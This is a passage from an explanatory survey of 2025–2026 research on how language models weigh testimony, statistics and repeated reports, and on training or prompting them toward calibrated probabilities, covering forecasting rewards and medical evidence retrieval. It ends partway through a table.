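The study also tested testimony from a source whose reports had been accurate 95% of the time. The source stated the probability of heads but not the number of tosses behind it. Such a report has no fixed weight, even for an ideal observer. Suppose the source says 25%, and an observer thinks there is a 95% chance that the source is right but has no idea what the probability of heads is if the source is wrong. If the next sixteen tosses include 4 heads, the chance that the source is right rises to about 99%. If they include 12 heads, it falls to about 1%, and the observer should rely almost entirely on the tosses.

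The models differed widely in how they treated such a statement. When asked about 100 tosses, Llama never revised it, and the five others that the researchers ran themselves treated it as worth 11 to 288 tosses. Reasoning lowered the figure to between 3 and 9 in the three models that used it, but they applied different rules. Some did not use the source once they had tosses to count, while others combined it with the tosses.

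When a memory summary keeps a rate but drops the count, the model likewise has to guess how much evidence the rate came from.

### Replacing a conversation with a summary

According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), the coding assistants Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI shorten long sessions by summarising them by default. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that compression tends to discard exceptions and specific values, such as numbers, before general patterns. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that summarising can also change how settled a conclusion appears.

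In the headache example, suppose the user reports headaches on 12 of the next 16 evenings. If the underlying rate hasn't changed, the best estimate is (16 + 12 + 1) / (64 + 16 + 2), or 35%. An assistant that gives its summary a weight of 9 will say 56%, and one that gives it a weight of 151 will say 30%. All three estimates would have been about 25% before the new reports, so testing the summary then would have found nothing wrong. Yao (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, found a similar problem with text in general. A shortened context's performance on the question it was made for doesn't reliably predict its performance on later ones.

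Li and colleagues note that no single correction factor will fix the error, because it can go in either direction. A better summary would be "headaches on 16 of 64 evenings, from the user's own reports", and the assistant would have to calculate with those numbers when new ones arrive.

The coin is an imperfect model of a patient because its bias never changes, which makes old tosses as informative as new ones. If a patient had headaches on a quarter of evenings, headaches on 12 or more of 16 evenings would happen by chance about once in 26,000 times. More likely, something has changed, perhaps a new tablet, and the older evenings should then count for much less. A summary should therefore keep the dates as well as the count.

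### One source split into several records

A summary can omit how much evidence there was, and a model can make the opposite mistake by counting one piece of evidence several times. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) used 104,402 trials on six small open-weight models to test how dividing text into records affects its influence on a model.

The main experiment used four 40-word passages from one document that supported one answer to a disputed question. The model received them either as one record or as four, with the same words in the same order. Splitting them into four records raised the probability of the supported answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. When the passages came from four separate sources, merging them into one record lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points.

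Part of this effect came from formatting, because four records have more headers and labels than one. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with six slots and the same total length in every prompt, changing only whether the text filled one slot or four. The effect shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points, and in a quarter of the comparisons it could have been due to chance.

They then wrote advertisements for invented products. Four texts in different styles restated the same three facts from one marketing brief. Spreading the texts over four records raised the product's chances by 10 to 27 points in three models and lowered them by 4 in the fourth. The effect also depended heavily on order, which these averages don't show. For one model, splitting a set of four independent reports raised the probability by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the other. The division into records clearly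 influences small models, but the size and even the direction of the effect are hard to predict for a new model.

Medical papers create the same problem even without an advertiser, because one clinical trial often leads to several papers that shouldn't be counted as independent evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave models the main report of a trial of erenumab, a migraine drug, and then either a later analysis of the same trial or the report of a different one. When they asked GPT-5.5 which of the two was independent, it answered correctly all ten times. But when they asked it in a separate conversation to weigh the evidence, it marked the later analysis as independent confirmation all five times. The result was the same for two other treatments.

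GPT-5.5 never made this mistake with an exact copy of a report, so the risk comes from retellings that differ. Telling it to combine evidence by trial reduced the error from four in five answers to none in both further cases where the researchers tried this. The same instruction didn't help two smaller models. Five clinical examples are also too few to estimate how often the error occurs in practice.

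An assistant can create the retellings itself, because some memory systems save a new note each time they use an old one. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, compared retrieving a stored claim six times with retrieving it and saving a reworded version each time. Retrieval alone made no difference. When the system also saved reworded versions, versions of the old claim crowded the search results, even after the researchers added a correction. Allowing only one note per original source and excluding notes that a correction had replaced raised accuracy from 82.5 to 92.0% with one model and from 78.2 to 91.6% with another. Some of that gain came from excluding the replaced notes.

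### When a repeated report adds something

Counting each source once is right for exact copies but too strict when later reports add some new information, as when three nurses examine the same patient. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built a test in which the correct amount of credit is known exactly.

Each puzzle has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources, and each source produces three reports. Any single report is right 65% of the time, so one "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. What varies is the correlation between reports from the same source. At a correlation of 0.3, the source itself is right 75% of the time, and each report misstates the source's view 20% of the time. Three reports of "yes" from that source then have a likelihood ratio of

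(0.75 × 0.8³ + 0.25 × 0.2³) / (0.25 × 0.8³ + 0.75 × 0.2³) ≈ 2.9

Three independent reports would have a ratio of 1.86³, or 6.4. On a scale where independent reports add up, the three correlated ones are worth 1.7. The same method gives the value of five reports:

| Correlation between reports | Three agreeing reports are worth | Five agreeing reports are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.76 |
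| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More retellings soon stop helping, because they can establish what the source believes but not whether the source is right. The first section's correction for related reports slightly overstates their value here. At a correlation of 0.3, it counts three reports as 1.9 independent ones and five as 2.3.

Shao and colleagues gave models all of these probabilities in the prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol calculated the right answer almost every time in 2,976 puzzles. Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning switched off, counted three fully dependent reports as 2.9 reports when they were worth one, and two open-weight models counted them as 3.4 and 5.5. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, instead mostly stayed close to the starting probability.

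The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error), in percentage points:

| Model | Independent reports: no instruction | Independent reports: count once | Fully dependent reports: no instruction | Fully dependent reports: count once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | under 1 | 21 | about 0 | about 0 |
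| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 | 21 | 18 | 3 |

The count-once instruction helped Haiku greatly when the reports were effectively copies of one another. It harmed both models when the reports were independent, because they followed it and discarded four of the six reports. A gentler note that warned against over-counting and under-counting, without giving a rule, did almost no harm to any of the four commercial models. The instruction helped more than the note in only three of 16 comparisons, two of them with Haiku when reports from the same source were strongly correlated.

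### Five retellings of one anecdote

Suppose a chatbot finds five forum posts about a tablet that caused a cough. The posts may describe five patients or retell one patient's story. The chatbot starts with a population rate of 10% and gives it the weight of 20 observations, 2 of them coughs. If the posts all describe one patient, the estimate for the next patient rises to (2 + 1)/21, or 14%. Mistakenly counting them as five patients raises it to (2 + 5)/25, or 28%.

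Reports from several people who saw the same patient cough are an intermediate case. Together they can be stronger evidence that the patient coughed than a single report would be, but they still count as only one patient when estimating how common the cough is.

A model usually has to guess which of these situations it is in. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the sources from the text alone, because the same five posts could have come from one patient or from five. In their tests on restyled advertisements, programs that look for copied text missed every link, but one that compared meanings found them. Comparing meanings is risky for anecdotes, though, because five patients with the same side effect will describe it in much the same way.

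Even the best models depend on information about the sources. When Shao and colleagues replaced the exact correlations with verbal descriptions in 998 of their puzzles, the share of answers that matched the exact result fell from 100% to 32% for Claude Opus 5.5 and to 44% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The models no longer had the figures needed to calculate that result, so many of these misses were reasonable estimates rather than errors in weighing the evidence. A chatbot reading a forum has even less information, and dates, usernames and links to an original post may help it more than another retelling.

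## 2025 to 2026: Training models on correct probabilities

One way to correct how a language model weighs evidence is to train it on problems for which researchers can calculate the correct probability. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with small open models, and it worked well on the problems they chose. Conflicts between a patient's account and the results of a clinical trial are harder to train on, because usually nobody can calculate the correct answer.

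### Learning from an ideal assistant

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which an assistant has to work out a traveller's preferences. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The traveller then reveals which flight they prefer. The travellers are simulated, and each has one of five fixed attitudes to each feature, from strongly preferring low values to strongly preferring high ones. This gives 624 possible travellers (5⁴ − 1), excluding the one with no preferences.

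With so few possibilities, a short program called the Bayesian Assistant can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It starts by giving all 624 travellers the same probability. After each round, it rules out those who would have chosen a different flight. If 200 remain after the first round, the probability of each rises from 1/624 to 1/200. The program then averages the preferences of the remaining travellers and recommends the flight that best suits that average.

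After five rounds, the Bayesian Assistant picked the traveller's preferred flight 81% of the time. Random guessing would get 33%. People acting as the assistant got 47%, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 51%, and three small open models got 37 or 38%. The small models barely improved after the first round, and giving one of them 30 rounds didn't help.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned the small models on 6,240 example conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller preferred. In the other, it made the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong, especially in the early rounds. The table shows how often each model was right after five rounds.

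| Model | Before training | Trained on true choices | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The skill carried over to tasks that weren't in the training examples. On a similar game about hotels, Gemma scored 37% before training, 53% after training on true choices and 66% after training on the guesses. On a game with real shopping products, where nobody could write an exact Bayesian Assistant, it scored 54%, 61% and 73%. Training directly on the shopping game raised its score to 84%, so the transfer was substantial but incomplete.

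A test with 500 real people showed a drawback of this training. The untrained models did well from the start, probably because they had learned from text that most people want cheap flights, but they didn't improve as they saw what each person chose. Gemma trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses started behind the untrained version but did improve, and it finished ahead when the researchers removed the effect of people's inconsistent choices. The Bayesian Assistant treats all preferences as equally likely at first, so Gemma had learned to update on the individual but also to begin without a base rate. A Bayesian Assistant that started from real travellers' preferences might teach a model to use the base rate and still update on the individual.

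### Why a wrong guess can teach more than the right answer

The traveller's true choice depends partly on preferences not yet revealed in the conversation. Suppose the evidence so far gives flight A a 60% chance of being the preferred one, flight B 30% and flight C 10%. In ten such conversations, the true choice will be A about six times, B three times and C once. The text doesn't explain the four exceptions, and a model trained on them may learn a pattern that isn't there. The Bayesian Assistant would normally recommend A all ten times, so every example would match the available evidence.

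With enough examples, true choices could teach a model the 60/30/10 split, because a model predicts best when its probabilities match the frequencies. But thousands of conversations were apparently not enough.

Qiu and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. The first was that occasional wrong answers keep a model from memorising its training examples. To test this, they trained Gemma on true choices with 40% replaced by random wrong ones, roughly the Bayesian Assistant's error rate. Gemma scored only 45%, which suggests that mistakes are useful when they follow from the evidence, not when they are random. The second explanation was that the Bayesian Assistant happened to start from a correct assumption, that these travellers' preferences were spread evenly. But Gemma still scored 71% when the Bayesian Assistant started from Gemma's own assumptions about travellers, and 66% when it started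 from the opposite ones.

### Whether the model uses its own belief

A model could copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without forming a belief about the traveller. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, mainly Gemma. The version trained on guesses agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation in 84% of cases, and the version trained on true choices in 69%. The uncertainty of the version trained on guesses also matched the Bayesian Assistant's more closely (a correlation of 0.61, against 0.30 for the other version), although its training examples had never stated a probability.

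The researchers used probes, which are simple programs that learn to read a quantity from a model's internal activity. The probes could read a belief about the traveller's preferences from the middle layers of both versions, and did so more accurately in the version trained on guesses. But a probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

To test that, Tsvilodub and colleagues altered the belief. For each feature, they averaged Gemma's internal state over the 500 conversations in which the evidence pointed most clearly to a particular preference, such as low prices. They blended this average into Gemma's internal state during new conversations and checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, it should. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 50%. The version trained on guesses scored 77%, and the version trained on true choices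 scored 52%. A random alteration of the same size had almost no effect.

They also swapped beliefs between the two versions. Beliefs from the guess-trained version raised the other's score from 52% to 61%, while the reverse swap lowered the guess-trained version's score from 77% to 61%. So training on guesses had produced better beliefs, but these explained only part of the gap between the two versions' scores.

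In a final test, the researchers took the beliefs that the probes had read from each version and put them into the Bayesian Assistant's formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant from 84% to 86% for the guess-trained version and from 69% to 78% for the version trained on true choices. The version trained on true choices therefore contained useful information about the traveller that it didn't fully use. It is less certain how little it used, because the researchers had chosen which layers to alter using the guess-trained version, and the version trained on true choices may store its beliefs elsewhere.

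### Bad beliefs and bad decisions

Advice can go wrong because the probability is wrong or because the decision doesn't follow from it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measure the two errors separately. They use problems with a known correct probability, state how bad each kind of mistake would be, and ask a model for both a probability and a decision.

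Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of an infection, and the doctor assigns a loss of 2 to an unnecessary test and 8 to a missed infection. The expected loss is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for testing and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 for not testing, so the doctor should test. With these losses, testing is better when the probability of infection is above 2/(2 + 8), or 20%.

The total loss is the expected cost of the model's decision minus that of the best decision, both calculated with the correct probability. It has two parts:

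total loss = belief loss + optimization residual

Belief loss is the additional loss from acting on the model's stated probability instead of the correct one. The optimization residual is the further increase or decrease in loss when the model's actual action differs from the one based on its stated probability.

| Stated probability | Decision | Belief loss | Optimization residual | Total loss |
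|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | Test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | Don't test | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 30% | Don't test | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | Test | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The 60% estimate is badly wrong but causes no loss here, because it is on the same side of the 20% threshold as the correct probability. Sun and colleagues therefore vary the costs, using nine thresholds from 10% to 90%. In the last row, the model makes the right decision despite stating the wrong probability, which suggests it used another estimate to decide. To compare problems, the researchers express each loss below as a percentage of the loss from the worst possible mistake (8 in this example).

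The researchers first tested existing models on tables of past cases. Each row listed up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and the model had to estimate the probability for a new case. When they reasoned before answering, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors with zero or one feature. They lost about 0.5% with three features and about 2% with five, mostly through belief loss. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 lost 2.9% with three features, and about three-quarters of that was optimization residual. When the researchers gave it the probability, it chose the matching action 88% of the time without reasoning and 100% of the time with reasoning.

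The errors on the larger tables come partly from a disagreement about the reference class. In these tables, the outcome depends only on how many features are present, not on which ones, but the prompt omits this. For a new case with two of the five features, the table has 50 rows with two features, but only about five with the same two. Sun and colleagues count the rate among all 50 as correct. When they instead used the rate among exact matches, GPT-5.5's loss with five features fell from 2.1% to about zero.

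GPT-5.5 had apparently chosen the narrowest class available. Five rows are a weak basis for an estimate, and a careful analyst would probably have used some information from the other 45. But nobody had told the model that the features were interchangeable, so calling its answer a failure of probabilistic reasoning is harsh.

### Four ways to reward a model

Sun and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. In the formulas below, p is the probability the model states and q is the correct probability.

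| What the training rewards | Reward |
|---|---|
| Beliefs only | 1 − (p − q)² |
| Decisions only | 1 − total loss / worst possible cost |
| Both, separately | The belief reward on half of the examples and the decision reward on the other half |
| A belief, then a matching decision | The belief reward for the first answer, then 1 − extra cost according to p / worst possible cost |

The last scheme rewards decisions that are consistent with the model's stated probability, even when that probability is wrong. A model that states 10% in the infection example and then orders the test has made the right decision. But by its own estimate, testing has an expected loss of 1.8 and not testing only 0.8, so its decision reward is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. The scheme relies on the belief reward to correct the probability.

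The researchers trained and tested the model on three tasks. One used the tables with five features. In the weather task, the model read descriptions of the atmosphere near Denver, estimated the probability of serious hail and decided whether to issue a warning. In the clinical task, it read artificial patient notes, estimated the probability of pneumonia or a cold and decided whether to investigate further. The table shows the change in each loss when the model gave its probability and its decision in separate conversations. Negative numbers are improvements.

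| Training | Tables: total loss | Tables: belief loss | Weather: total loss | Weather: belief loss | Clinical: total loss | Clinical: belief loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs only | −3.1 | −4.5 | −2.4 | −12.5 | −2.5 | −7.9 |
| Decisions only | −1.5 | −1.3 | −18.4 | −2.0 | −18.0 | −3.5 |
| Both, separately | −4.2 | −4.8 | −15.9 | −13.6 | −15.3 | −6.9 |
| Belief, then decision | −4.1 | −4.6 | −0.8 | −13.6 | −4.2 | −7.6 |

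Training on beliefs made the stated hail probabilities much better but hardly changed the warnings, whereas training on decisions greatly improved the warnings but left the probabilities nearly as bad as before. Someone who checked only the warnings from the model trained on decisions would think its probabilities were good too, but it would still give a farmer a poor estimate of the chance of hail.

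The results changed when the model stated its probability before deciding in the same conversation. Training on beliefs now reduced the weather loss by 11.1 points, because the model could read its improved estimate before acting. The belief-then-decision scheme reduced it by 12.2 points. The benefit of training on decisions alone shrank from 18.4 points to 3.2, which suggests that this model had learned to go directly from the weather description to the warning, and that stating a bad probability first interfered with this.

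Rewarding both separately was the most dependable scheme. It reduced total loss on all three tasks in both formats, for Qwen and a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. Training Llama on beliefs alone made its weather decisions worse in both formats. The gains also held for costs the model hadn't trained on, and for a version of the clinical task that also let the model defer the decision. But Sun and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each task and tested it on that same task, so training a model on hail may not improve its decisions about infections.

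### Probabilities from a written program

Flights and hail are narrow subjects, and somebody had to write an exact model of each. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model do this instead. It generated a situation, such as a tournament in which a usually strong player loses one match, and questions about it. It then wrote a probabilistic program, which is code that specifies how likely each fact is and how the facts affect one another. Running the program gave a probability for every answer from 0 to 100. The method produced nearly 60,000 questions about roughly 15,000 situations in sport, healthcare and everyday life.

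The researchers trained two small models to reproduce the whole distribution, by minimising

loss = −Σ pₖ log p̂ₖ

where pₖ is the program's probability for answer k and p̂ₖ is the model's. If the program gives a player's strength a 50% chance of being 60 and a 50% chance of being 80, the model learns to split its probability between the two. Training on the average alone would teach it to answer 70, which the program considers impossible. Training on the whole distribution worked better on every outside test.

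The trained models came closer to the programs' answers on new kinds of situation, including healthcare questions when they had trained only on sport. They also came closer to people's judgments. Llama 3 8B's answers accounted for 51% of the variation in human answers before training and 78% after it, which is about the same as for programs in earlier work.

On other tests, the training mostly improved calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. On a broad test of academic knowledge, Llama's average calibration error fell from 28 percentage points to 11, while its accuracy rose only from 60.0 to 61.2%. On the flight game from Qiu and colleagues, the model became less overconfident about travellers without learning much about what they wanted. Its accuracy rose from 37.8 to 39.3%, and its log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, fell from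 2.91 to 1.25, still worse than the 1.10 it would have scored by giving each flight an equal chance.

### Who decides what is correct

All of these methods need a correct probability, or at least a Bayesian Assistant that can calculate one. In the flight game, the researchers had defined the travellers. The hail probabilities came from a network that weather experts designed in the 1990s, so "correct" meant agreement with the experts' model rather than with actual weather. In the work by Zhang and colleagues, it meant agreement with a program that a language model had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on those questions than the untrained Llama, a much weaker model, so the scores may partly measure how well a model predicts the programs' assumptions.

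The example of a user's cough has the same problem. In the first section, the estimate for the next relative was 22% or 11%, depending on whether the population rate counted as 20 observations or 200. Labelling this example 22% teaches the model that families differ a lot, but neither the family's message nor an ordinary trial can show whether they do. The label also depends on a guess about how many uneventful prescriptions went unreported. If the labeller guesses wrong, the model will learn to make the same error consistently.

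Trainers could partly avoid this by stating every relevant fact in the problem, including how much families differ and how the reports were collected. The model would then learn to combine these facts correctly, which the best reasoning models can already do when they have the numbers. In a real conversation, the model would still have to estimate these facts.

### Rewarding forecasts of real events

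Trainers don't need to know the correct probability if they can wait and see what happens. They can use a proper scoring rule, a reward that a forecaster maximises on average by stating the probability it really believes. The simplest is the Brier score. With y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the reward is −(p − y)². If the true probability is q, the average reward is

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

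The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best choice is p = q. Apart from a constant, this is the belief reward Sun and colleagues used, but the trainer doesn't need to know q.

Suppose 60% of patients who have coughed on one ACE inhibitor cough again on the next. A model that predicts 60% for these patients scores −0.24 on average. One that predicts the population rate of 10% scores −0.49, and one that is certain of a cough because the patient had one before scores −0.40. Training on these patients' outcomes could therefore teach a model to avoid both mistakes.

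Rewarding a model on single outcomes is noisy. If 60% of patients cough, a model that says 90% will score better than one that says 60% every time a patient coughs, and only the average over many cases shows that the 60% forecast is better. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can also teach a model to produce reasoning that rationalises whatever happened.

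Training on outcomes nevertheless works for public events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The model matched or beat the accuracy of o1, a leading OpenAI model of the time, and was much better calibrated. In *FutureWorld* (2026), researchers kept training a model each day as answers to live questions came in.

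Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five proper scoring rules in a larger study, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. The Brier score here measures error, so lower is better.

| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.186 | 11.0 points |
| Trained with the Brier reward | 0.165 | 5.7 points |
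| Trained with a logarithmic reward | 0.165 | 4.3 points |

Some of this gain may come from learning a base rate. Only 28.5% of the events in the test happened, and a forecaster who gave that figure every time would score 0.204, not far behind the untrained model. After training, the model gave many more low probabilities, but it improved only slightly at ranking events that happened above events that didn't, from 72% of pairs to 75%. Learning a base rate is useful, but this one is specific to this set of questions, and a model could apply it to other sets where it is wrong.

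Forecasting from a fixed set of articles also leaves out the search for evidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to search a news archive and forecast each event on several dates before it was decided. They divide a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, from evidence it didn't find, and a reporting gap, from misjudging the evidence it had. Errors in weighing testimony against statistics are part of the reporting gap. The model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and reductions in both gaps contributed to the improvement. The questions often had more than two possible answers, and giving each answer equal probability would have scored 0.771. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to do its own searches, and its calibration improved by 30 to 40%.

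A common form of reinforcement learning can undo the effect of the scoring rule. It divides each reward by the spread of rewards among the model's answers to the same question, and Ye and colleagues prove that this can shift the probability the model is trained to give. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's forecasts cluster near 80%. Their Brier rewards will vary about four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the spread therefore makes the model learn less from the cases where the event doesn't happen. This multiplies the odds by four, from 4:1 to 16:1, so the model learns to forecast about 94%. Ye and colleagues leave out the division, as Turtel and colleagues did when they compared the five scoring rules.

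Open-ended questions cause a different problem, because the model has to supply an answer as well as a probability. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model trained only on the Brier score answered about 40% of the time with "Unknown" and almost no confidence. A low-confidence guess earned little reward even when it was correct. Adding a reward for correct answers cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

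### What outcomes could teach about testimony

These forecasting studies used public events such as elections, court rulings and inflation figures. To learn when a patient's experience should outweigh a trial, a model would need many cases that include the patient's account, the relevant statistics and what happened next. Medical records contain some of these cases, such as those of patients who reported a side effect and later took a similar drug. But doctors tend not to prescribe the drug again after a bad reaction, so the patients who do take it again probably had milder or more doubtful reactions. A model trained on their records would learn to give a past reaction too little weight.

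Rare harms are hard to learn to predict accurately, even from complete records. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a model that predicts 1% overstates the risk a hundredfold, yet its average Brier reward is only 0.0001 below the best possible. The logarithmic reward is more sensitive to small probabilities, but Turtel and colleagues rounded every forecast below 0.1% up to 0.1%, so a model couldn't have learned this rate from their version either. For rare harms, a model will still have to rely on counts that people have made.

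Some questions have no observable outcome, such as whether the user would have coughed without the tablet, so developers can't directly reward a model for getting the cause right. The model could instead forecast whether the cough will stop when the user stops the tablet and return when they restart it. Those results are observable and are also the best evidence about the cause.

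## 2025 to 2026: Teaching models to judge study quality and resist pressure

When nobody can calculate the correct probability, developers can still teach a model rules, such as preferring trials to case reports, withholding judgment when information is missing, and not giving in to a user who merely insists. Most of these rules improve some test score, but it is less clear that they help a model tell good reports from bad ones, because a model can also look more careful by trusting users less or answering less often.

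### Evidence hierarchies in search systems

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-R²*, put an evidence hierarchy between the search engine and the model. Their system rewrites a medical question in professional terms, searches about a million papers, encyclopedia entries, books and guidelines, and ranks what it finds by

score = level × type × (1 + α × usefulness)

The level ranges from 9 for a systematic review to 1 for expert opinion. A randomized trial gets 8 and a case report gets 2, so the trial scores four times as high, all else being equal. "Type" measures whether the kind of document suits the question, and α sets the weight of usefulness. When documents contradict each other, the system removes the lower-ranked ones before the model reads them.

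Usefulness is how much a document helps a small model predict a reference answer. Another language model writes that answer, so a document that contradicts it will tend to score zero, even if the document reports a good trial and the reference answer is wrong.

Across four open models and eight medical datasets, average accuracy was 53.3% with ordinary retrieval and 60.4% with Med-R². This is a gain of 7 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 13.27%. Adding only the re-ranking step to ordinary retrieval raised accuracy by 1 to 8 points on five of the datasets. That step combines the hierarchy with type and usefulness, so the hierarchy's own contribution is unknown.

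A related system, *Med-R³* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), builds the evidence hierarchy into training. It uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to search while it reasons. In one stage, each retrieved document earns points for its type of evidence, from 6 for a systematic review and 5 for a randomized trial down to 2 for a case report and 1 for expert opinion, and the average is part of the reward. Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.0% on average after this training, compared with 50.0% after a general method for training models to search. Without the reward for evidence level, it scored 54.2%.

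Training on the average score has the unfortunate side effect of discouraging the model from looking for case reports. A search that returns five randomized trials earns 5 points, and one that returns four trials and a case report earns 4.4, even if the case report describes a harm that none of the trials recorded.

*META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) borrows more from meta-analysis. The system scores 15 retrieved articles by publication type, date and a language model's judgment of their methods. It drops articles that conflict too much with the rest, unless it rates them as reliable. It then compares each study's patients, treatment and outcomes with the user's situation. The table gives accuracy on 5,000 exam questions for four sizes of Qwen2.5.

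| Model size (parameters) | No articles | Articles in random order | META-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.1% | 28.8% | 30.8% |
| 7 billion | 50.6% | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| 14 billion | 58.4% | 56.9% | 60.9% |
| 32 billion | 62.1% | 60.3% | 64.3% |

All four models were less accurate with unsorted articles than with none, so much of META-RAG's advantage over unsorted articles comes from reversing that loss. Compared with no articles, META-RAG raised these models' accuracy by at most 2.5 points and lowered the smallest model's by 4 points. The paper's headline gain of 11.4 points is for Llama 3 8B on 300 questions, where accuracy was 32.6% with unsorted articles, 38.7% with none and 44.0% with META-RAG.

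On those 300 questions, removing the comparison with the user's situation lowered performance by 9 points, while removing the reliability scores lowered it by 4. The sample is small, but the result suggests that finding studies of similar patients may matter more than ranking study designs.

### What a fixed ranking does to an early warning

The tests of all three systems rely heavily on exam questions, which have settled answers. On such questions, an article that disagrees with the others is usually wrong, so dropping it usually helps. But an early report of a rare harm may be right even though it disagrees with the other articles.

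Suppose seven articles support the claim that a drug is safe and one case report opposes it. META-RAG removes each article in turn and measures how much the disagreement falls. Removing the case report eliminates all the disagreement, so the system treats the report as the outlier and keeps it only if its methods look reliable, which is rare for case reports. Med-R² would drop the report because it contradicts higher-ranked evidence.

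A trial that finds no harm and a case report that suggests harm may not contradict each other. A trial of 3,000 people has a 74% chance of missing a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, so finding no cases lowers the odds of harm by only about a quarter. A few birth defects like those McBride saw after thalidomide could raise those odds several hundredfold. A system that kept the trial and ignored the case report would be ignoring much stronger evidence than it kept.

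A fixed ranking wouldn't always fail this way. In 1961, the belief that the placenta would protect a fetus from thalidomide rested largely on theory and expert opinion, which rank below case reports, so McBride's letter would have outranked it. But a clinical guideline recommending the drug for morning sickness would have outranked the letter, because Med-R² gives guidelines a 7.

Judging how each study was done is more promising than ranking it by its label. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) uses language models to extract details such as sample size and randomization, compare each paper with its registration and protocol, and link each judgment to a passage of text. The extracted information matched experts' labels for 221 of 242 items in trial protocols and 294 of 370 in published results. Nobody has yet compared *Kurate*'s overall grades with experts' grades.

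Kurate also has fixed rules that can override a good grade. It excluded 2,287 of 4,347 papers as supporting evidence, including 72 of the 280 with its top grade. It can exclude a paper for lack of randomization alone, so it would probably exclude a case report. That is reasonable when choosing between treatments but not when looking for unexpected harms.

The ranking could instead depend on the question. Med-R² already sorts questions into categories such as treatment, prognosis and cause, but it uses them to reword the search and keeps the same hierarchy for all of them. For questions about unexpected harms, it could use the reversed hierarchy that Vandenbroucke proposed for discovery, which puts case reports first.

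### Asking whether the evidence is sufficient

A simpler intervention is to make the model check whether it has enough evidence before it answers. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt that told models to list the evidence they had and lacked, decide whether they had enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if they didn't. Four models each answered 300 medical questions with this prompt and with an ordinary one. About four in five of the questions had missing or uncertain information.

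GPT-5.4-nano, used as a judge, rated 49.3% of the ordinary answers and 24.7% of the prompted ones as unsafely overconfident, a reduction of 24.6 points. When Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same answers, the reduction was only 13.1 points. Two physicians reviewed 46 answers that GPT-5.4-nano had rated unsafe and Claude Sonnet 5 had rated safe. They agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 every time, so the smaller reduction is probably more accurate.

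On cases with enough information for a diagnosis, the prompt also reduced the share of correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%, with large differences between models. The overconfidence figures below come from the first judge.

| Model | Overconfident, ordinary prompt | Overconfident, sufficiency prompt | Change in correct diagnoses on complete cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | −2 points |
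| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | −7 points |
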